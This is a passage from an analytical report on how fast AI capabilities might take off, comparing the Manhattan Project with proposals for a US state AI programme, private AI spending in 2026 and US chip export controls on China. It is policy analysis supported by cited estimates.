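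Secrecy slowed the German work but did little to speed up the American work. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, such as graphite or heavy water. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish results that would have exposed the error, so the Germans depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Luck also played a part, because Soviet physicists had published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently never noticed.

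With enough money, Groves could build a factory in a year or two, but he could not have trained another physicist of Fermi's ability before the war ended. Ord distinguishes "insight", which depends on a few very talented people, from "grind", which a government can increase with money and labour. The United States had unusually many such people because it had many good universities and because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe.

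### A race against a rival that had stopped

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew as much as the Americans did.

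That was roughly true, but in 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, the German leadership made the opposite decision and lowered the priority of its own programme. It had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not sustain in the middle of a war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. It was right about the effort but underestimated the Americans. So the same war sped up the work in a rich country that was safe from bombing and slowed it in a country under heavier strain. Nuclear research in the Soviet Union also lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941.

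The Allies took more than two years to become sure of the German decision. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves answered in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any doubt remained. In February the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the troops into Europe to investigate German science, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not entirely convinced until the spring of 1945.

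By Ord's figures, 51 per cent of the programme's total spending occurred in 1944. The United States therefore spent more than half the money after British intelligence had concluded that there was no serious competitor.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left over this. A Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944, he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, no other scientist left the project on moral grounds.

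Rotblat later explained why colleagues who, like him, had joined because of Germany stayed on the project. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. The money already spent gave politicians another reason to continue. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

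A race can therefore continue after the rival that prompted it has stopped. Intelligence officers can find a rival's factories much more easily than they can prove that none exist, and by the time they are confident, their own country's project has a workforce, a budget and new uses. This is a problem for the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Germany had in effect held back since 1942, and the United States continued both before and after it learned this. The case is an imperfect test, because the two countries were at war and neither had offered restraint. But it suggests that learning of a rival's restraint may not be enough to stop a programme already under way.

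### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet programme restarted in 1943 with only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, but by then it had excellent information. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviets, had sent them a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of its contents. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb.

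Sometimes Soviet physicists needed only to know that something was possible. They had considered only reactors with uranium spread evenly through the graphite or heavy water, and had correctly calculated that these would need enriched uranium. Once they knew that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they looked for other arrangements and found the right one almost immediately. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, also gave them a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

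The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 settled the largest remaining doubt by showing that an atomic bomb could be built. The Soviet government expanded its programme at once and tested a bomb in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it one to two years. If so, spying cut the American lead from five or six years to four. Uranium captured in Germany also helped. The head of the Soviet programme thought it brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

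Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Britain is a useful comparison because its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and knew that a bomb was possible, but Britain still took seven more years to test its own. Britain was also poorer and had to build its own plants, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wartime urgency alone.

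Ord concludes from the Soviet successes that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would probably leak its main ideas within two months to two years. If ideas leaked that quickly, a developer that planned to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards would have almost no lead left for the safety work. Stolen ideas might also be more useful in AI than they were for the bomb. The Soviets took eight years to test a bomb after receiving the MAUD summary because they also needed uranium, reactors and a chemical industry. A country that already had enough chips could use a stolen algorithm within weeks.

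### What lasted after the war

Wartime research may also have raised the rate of invention long after the rivalry with Germany ended. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organised most American wartime research. It signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

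Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each made up of one county and one field of technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated what share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 came from the agency's funding. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares. Patenting in the two groups grew in parallel before 1940, which makes it less likely that the agency had simply picked places that were about to boom.

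Relative to pre-war levels, a cluster with twice the wartime share had about 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no funding. Gross and Sampat attribute the growth to firms and inventors gathering where the new expertise was. Neither the wartime contractors' own patents nor continued government money explains it. The whole effect came from counties that were already among the top 5 per cent for invention.

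These numbers do not show that the war made American technology as a whole advance 30 per cent faster, because the gap between two counties would also grow if firms simply moved their research from one to the other. A comparison across countries partly addresses this problem. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting after the war rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France. But some of that research might otherwise have happened in Europe. The result also comes mainly from electronics, and Manhattan Project patents make up only about one in eight of the wartime inventions in the data.

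In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economic historian Field (2025) is more sceptical about the war's benefits. Field estimates that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. Factories became much better at making bombers and tanks, but most of that skill was of little use once production stopped. The two findings are compatible because Field measures production, while Gross and Sampat measure invention. Together they suggest that a crash programme has more lasting benefits when it pays for general research than when it pays for single-purpose plants. An AI programme would probably have more lasting benefits than the Manhattan Project, since data centres built for one model can also run the next.

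### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ord warns against using the bomb as a guide to later technologies. One large difference is that no private industry was building a bomb in 1942, and the government was the only possible customer. The US government could increase spending more than a hundredfold because it had been spending almost nothing. AI companies already compete for chips, power and researchers, so a government could add money but could not repeat a hundredfold increase. It would probably gain more by combining existing chips and researchers in one project, which would mean taking over or directing private companies.

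The shortage of physicists may not carry over to AI either. In the 1940s money could buy routine work but very little insight. If AI systems come to do research as well as people, a government will be able to buy insight by buying chips, and extra spending could shorten the work by more than it did for the bomb. Until then, AI projects will face a shortage like the one Groves faced, because the few people who can do the best research already have jobs.

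The most important difference from AI is that a bomb does not help design the next bomb. Lessons from one design did carry over to the next, and a fusion bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger, but people still had to do the design work. By the end of the war the United States could enrich enough uranium for about one bomb every two months, and owning more bombs did not raise that rate. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a state can make a technology arrive sooner, but it provides little evidence about the speed of a takeoff that follows.

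A software feedback loop can widen the gap between a leading project and its rival. In the earlier example, r = 2 and the first doubling takes 6 months. If two projects have equal chips and share nothing, but one starts six months earlier, the leader's software is twice as good when the second project starts. By the time the leader has made its 32-fold gain, its software is about seven times as good as its rival's, although the lead is still six months. The Soviet Union was able to catch up from four years behind the United States in the 1940s, but a project only a few months behind during a fast takeoff might not be.

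## Proposals for a state crash programme to build superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American AI crash programme in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He argued that a country that reached superintelligence a year or two before its rivals could easily defeat them, even if they had nuclear weapons. He expected that once China's leaders understood this, China would compete seriously by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States could and by stealing American algorithms.

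In his essay *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required outright nationalisation, since the project could be a joint venture with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. He called this a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option, because private companies could not keep out Chinese spies or be trusted with a weapon like superintelligence.

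The reply *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that investment will keep growing, that it will be enough to automate all mental work, and that the result will be essential to military competition. It denies that a government takeover follows from these claims. No takeover had happened by December 2026, but Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed.

### From the essay to the Genesis Mission

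The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It wanted multi-year contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders first. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it did not propose a merger. Its members were still pressing Congress for the programme in February 2025, according to Axios's *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

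President Trump made the same comparison a year later, when his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order was about using AI in science, not building AGI. It told the Secretary of Energy to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents in one platform for researchers. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try out the platform on one of them. The order provided no new money and did not give the government control of any AI company.

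By July 2026 the Genesis Mission had over $5 billion in federal commitments, 278 funded projects and a consortium of more than 340 members, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Eleven companies later promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, promised $1 billion of that.

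*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) announced funding that brought the number of projects to 297, with 12 larger awards worth a total of $159 million. They pay for work on fusion reactors, the structure of RNA, geothermal wells and similar subjects. The department uses "Super Intelligence" for science to mean AI tools for scientists, not the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

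The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, went into service in November 2026, according to Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). It entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chip maker AMD, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* describes plans for two clusters of about 10,000 AI chips each at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories in 2026, and one of 100,000 at Argonne in 2027. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, an undated web page from Argonne's computing centre, describes the two Argonne machines as "in early stages of development".

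Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In an interview (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), he disputed reports that the Energy Department was taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

The mission's effect on takeoff is probably small, and its work on the electricity grid may matter more than its computers. Gil told Power Magazine that 80 to 90 per cent of applications to connect to the grid have deficiencies. The department is building AI agents to help applicants correct them, which could let the grid operator begin studying a project up to a year sooner. If this works for power plants that supply data centres, companies could use new chips earlier.

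### How large a training run could a national project manage?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about 500 times that used for the largest training run when they wrote. They thought the project would put the United States roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

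They reached this figure in two ways. One starts from money. At its peak, the Apollo programme took NASA's budget to 0.8 per cent of US output, which would be $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed that the project spends this much for three years, that 80 per cent of it buys hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. All the chips then work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

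0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The final 2 is there because chips run twice as fast with less precise numbers.

The other method starts from Nvidia's sales. If these continued on trend, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

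The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of that capacity to one place under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

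The estimate depends much more on pooling compute than on extra spending, since both methods assume about as much spending as the private trend already implied. Berg and Ho calculate that putting American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much. Training compute grows about fourfold a year on Epoch's trend, so pooling alone would provide about a year's growth. The rest of the gain seems to come from using nearly all the chips for one training run, which would leave few for experiments or paying customers.

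Berg and Ho were not predicting such a project, and they give reasons why it might fall short. A war over Taiwan might prompt it but would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for trial runs before they risk a very large one, and money does little to shorten that time.

No project had started by December 2026, so the date of 2027 now looks too early. The funding assumption looks too low, because private companies have since gone well beyond it.

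A larger training run also affects the arrival date more directly than takeoff speed. If the national project reached human-level AI research two years early, it would have about 4.5 times as many chips as the leading company had at that time. But if compute triples each year, the company would have nine times its current number two years later. The project would therefore begin takeoff with about half as many chips as the company would have had later, and at λ = 1 its takeoff would last about twice as long. A successful crash programme need not produce a faster takeoff, although this example oversimplifies by assuming that the arrival date depends only on the size of the largest training run.

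### Private spending in 2026

Relative to the size of the economy, companies now spend much more on computing than the US government spent on the atomic bomb. In October 2026, Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These plans total $720–740 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

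Berg and Ho's figures imply US output of about $30.5 trillion in 2025, which gives these shares:

| | Amount, scaled to 2025 output where historical | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies, plans for 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments by July 2026 | over $5 billion | about 0.02% |

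The companies' share is slightly overstated because output grew in 2026. If output grew by 5 per cent in cash terms, the share is 2.3 per cent. Some of the spending also goes to Amazon's warehouses and to data centres abroad. But even if half of it pays for AI computing in the United States, that half is nearly three times the wartime share. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they match the $5 billion committed to Genesis in a little over two days.

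A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore add only about a sixth to what these four companies already spend. If it raised research input by a sixth, takeoff in the earlier example (λ = 1, r = 2) would take about 14.5 months instead of 17.

### What a state could still add

The government could do more by directing resources than by paying for them. Pooling chips is the clearest example, because no company can make its competitors hand over their data centres. The government could also speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and more money would not have fixed that delay immediately. A DX Rating would not fix it either if every AI company had one, because the rating only changes who gets scarce equipment first.

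Government money would matter more if private money ran short. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that worries about AI spending helped to wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, in late October 2026. Five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion that year, and the spending was reducing their cash flow.

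The four companies barely changed their 2026 plans in October, so the decline had not yet slowed construction, but a longer one could. The Commission's proposed multi-year contracts would guarantee companies some income, but a programme at the wartime share of output could replace only about a sixth of the four companies' spending. If investors forced them to cut that spending by half, the government would have to spend about $365 billion a year to make up the difference, three times the wartime share.

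The effect of such a rescue on takeoff would depend on r. A collapse in investment could turn a fast takeoff into a slow one if r is below 1. If r is well above 1, the collapse would matter mainly if it came before takeoff began.

### What state control could cost

A state project would also have drawbacks, some of which would slow it down. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Some researchers would refuse these conditions and others would fail the vetting. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, a large number in China. Refugees from Europe were one of the Manhattan Project's main advantages, and a project that admitted only citizens would give up a similar advantage.

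The benefit of more chips could outweigh the loss of researchers. Suppose a project has 4.5 times the compute of the leading company but only two thirds as many researchers. On Greenblatt's exponents, the smaller staff would slow research by 20 per cent and the extra compute would nearly double its speed, making the project about 1.6 times as fast as the company. The loss of researchers would also matter less as AI took over the research, so it would delay the start of takeoff more than it would slow takeoff itself.

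Secrecy could hinder the project more. If security officers tell each team only what it needs for its own work, teams repeat one another's mistakes, and this would still happen if AI did the research. The project would also get fewer outside ideas, since foreign and academic researchers would share less with people who could not reply.

Reorganisation also takes time. Aschenbrenner wants the government to step in a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, because a merger in the middle of one would be chaotic. In the earlier example, a company takes 17 months to make a 32-fold gain on its own chips. Suppose a merger would give it 4.5 times as many chips but stop all work for six months. A merger at the start would save about 13 months of research, more than making up for the six-month stop. After the second doubling, the company has only 6.6 months of work left, so the extra chips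 would save just over five months. A merger from then on would make takeoff longer.

### One project or several

Merging the American AI companies, or those of all the democracies, could lengthen or shorten takeoff, depending on how the merged project used its advantage. The next table shows how long a 32-fold improvement in software would take at r = 2, if one company would need six months for the first doubling. It assumes that companies share nothing and that their stocks of chips stay fixed.

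| Months for the 32-fold gain | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company alone | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| Merged project with 4.5 times the chips | 3.8 | 10.3 |

The merged project would also have every company's discoveries from the start, which the table leaves out.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead so that it can use some of it for safety. He gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which he thinks would be impossible with a lead of only two months. At λ = 1, a merged project that paused for six months would take just under 10 months in all. That is still faster than the company alone, but people would have six months to examine the systems at the most dangerous stage, whereas the company at full speed would complete the last doubling in six weeks. The merged project would have to pause for more than 13 months to make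 takeoff longer than without the merger.

A merger would also end the race between the companies that joined it. In Gan's model of three racing companies, takeoff lasted 18 months if they competed and 69 months if they followed a common rule. A single owner could impose such a rule. But the companies in the model have no foreign rival, and a government would create the merged project to beat one. If its leaders feared China as much as the companies now fear each other, the merger would only replace a race between companies with a race between states that have more resources.

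The case for merging therefore depends on whether the lead would be real and whether the people in charge would slow down. Ord estimated that the main ideas of a project with the security of Los Alamos would leak within two months to two years, and two months would not cover a six-month pause. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out, and an AI project with trillions of dollars from Congress would be under similar pressure to produce something. Aschenbrenner does not assume that the project would be competent, only that startups would be worse.

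Several companies can also check one another in ways that one secret project cannot. If one finds a dangerous flaw in its models, others can look for the same flaw in theirs, and staff who object to their employer's methods can work elsewhere. A merged project would put all the models and staff under one chain of command. Aschenbrenner considers that an advantage, because courts, Congress and military tradition have long restrained the people who control American weapons, while nothing comparable restrains a chief executive. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence could let whoever controls it overpower those same institutions, and Congress may know little about a secret programme, as happened with the Manhattan Project.

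A government could also protect the companies without merging them. It could guard their data centres, vet staff with access to the most capable models and help to catch spies, while the companies kept their own chips and management. This would preserve more of the lead over China, but the companies would still race each other, so none of them could safely use that lead to slow down unless they all agreed to do so. If the government wanted caution, it would also need to enforce such an agreement.

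### Who gains from the race

Some people who promote a race with China have a financial interest in it. The Commission's proposal would give public money to the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Jacob Helberg, one of the Commission's 12 members, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. The recommendation does not mention any Chinese programme to build AGI, although such a programme would be the most obvious reason for an American crash programme. Rendall and colleagues saw little sign in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence.

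Policy has also followed the parts of the race argument that suit the industry. Axios reported in early 2025 that politicians in both parties wanted to beat China, while neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation of AI. The Genesis Mission then made the government a partner of the AI companies and left them in control of their models. The companies' $2.4 billion for its consortium consists of tools and credits for their own products, which may win them future customers. Nobody in Washington has adopted Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the companies under government control, the part of the argument their owners would have the most reason to resist.

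This evidence is suggestive but limited. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, so Helberg's position alone cannot explain the recommendation, and companies that would profit from a race may still be right about the danger of losing one. The industry is also divided, since Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, wants to slow frontier AI development.

There is also a serious security argument that does not depend on anyone's profits. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company, and that their research is open to sabotage as well as theft. The public cannot check this claim, but it is plausible. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its military guards and censored mail, and AI companies hold secrets that a thief can copy in seconds.

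The risk that China will steal American models is a reason for better security, but not necessarily for a faster programme. If China can steal whatever American companies build, building models sooner also gives them to China sooner. A government worried about theft could begin by protecting existing models, which would cost far less than a crash programme and make any later decision to slow down less risky.

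## US chip export controls and Chinese AI, 2022 to 2026

A government can try to slow a rival's AI instead of speeding up its own. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the main purpose of these controls is to limit the compute China can use to build advanced AI.

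### The rules since October 2022

The US rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and Chinese companies bought them legally for about a year. The rules also covered chip-making equipment. China already could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Chhabra (2025), head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to block their sale.

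The October 2023 revision dropped the condition about links, so the A800 and H800 also needed licences. It exempted consumer chips but required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below the new limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rules now also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters were later unsure whether this still applied, and the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

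Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. It does less than a sixth as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume before China would restart shipments of essential materials (SemiAnalysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*), which means China won the concession by withholding its own exports.

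On 2 December 2025, Chhabra asked senators not to let China have the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow its sale there. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's performance. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

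In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The Chinese government was also holding them back. It let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips each company was allowed to buy under US rules, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Meanwhile, the same Commerce official was pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

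Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of arithmetic capacity. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

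The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and did not resolve their dispute over chips.

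As of December 2026, Nvidia cannot sell China its best chips, can sell it H200s with a licence, and needs a licence to supply large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. At least one gap remains, because Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out.

### How much compute each side has

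About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is smaller when measured by who owns the chips instead of where they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That share had been falling, but the figure excludes smuggled chips.

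Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server, that would be about a million H100s, which is within Epoch's range.

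Neither share counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule is meant to stop this, and early signs suggest it will have some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

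China's own production is growing but is still small. These are Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and for Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Chhabra told senators that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about 100 to 1, a far larger gap than these figures suggest. Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories can supply enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest use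 foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei's largest known data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

### How far Chinese models trail

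In late 2026, Chinese companies trail American ones by months, though their shortage of compute might suggest a gap of years. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. At the start of the year, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

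The gap has widened and narrowed within that range. It was widest after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when Chinese companies took more than a year to catch up. It was narrow in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first prominent model of that kind, four months earlier. Test scores suggest the gap has narrowed since 2023. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, cites Stanford's AI Index for a difference of 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. But the earlier figure is a range and probably comes from several tests, and when both sides score close to the maximum on a test, their scores will converge even if one side is still well ahead.

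The true lead is probably longer than a comparison of public models would indicate. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the acceleration that METR measured at the company in October involved unreleased models. A lag of the same number of months also represents more progress when models improve faster. If American companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a one-year lag used to.

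### What less compute does to speed

Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say scarce compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. SemiAnalysis says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek in training its next model.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China (72 per cent against 10). A rough calculation using Greenblatt's exponents for research by humans suggests that a country with equal researchers and a seventh of the compute works at about 41 per cent of the speed. If China had worked alone at that speed since October 2022, it would have fallen more than two years further behind by now. It has not, so something is making up for much of the missing compute. Rented chips and borrowed ideas are probably part of the explanation.

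The shortage would matter more during takeoff, when the AI systems doing the research run on the same chips. In the earlier example with r = 2 and λ = 1, the leading country makes a 32-fold gain in software in 17 months, while a country with a seventh of the chips and no access to the leader's ideas would need ten years. At λ = 0.5, the leader would take 22 months and the follower nearly five years. Export controls that have delayed China by months so far could therefore delay it by years during takeoff, if it can't copy the leader's ideas.

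The controls also take effect faster than they used to. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60 per cent of the compute ever sold, so a country that loses access to new chips soon has only a small share of the world's total. Because of the same growth, relaxing the rules could undo years of restriction. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so a sale of that size would have more than doubled its stock.

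The export controls do not slow AI development in the United States, the leading country. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, and those that don't go to China can go to American companies. The January rule in effect gives American buyers priority. If every chip now in China were in the United States, American compute would rise by 14 per cent and the 17-month takeoff would shrink to just under 15 months. The real effect is smaller, because some of those chips are Chinese-made and would not have gone to American data centres. Even so, the controls seem likely to make takeoff slightly faster at the frontier and much slower in China.

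### DeepSeek and efficiency under scarcity

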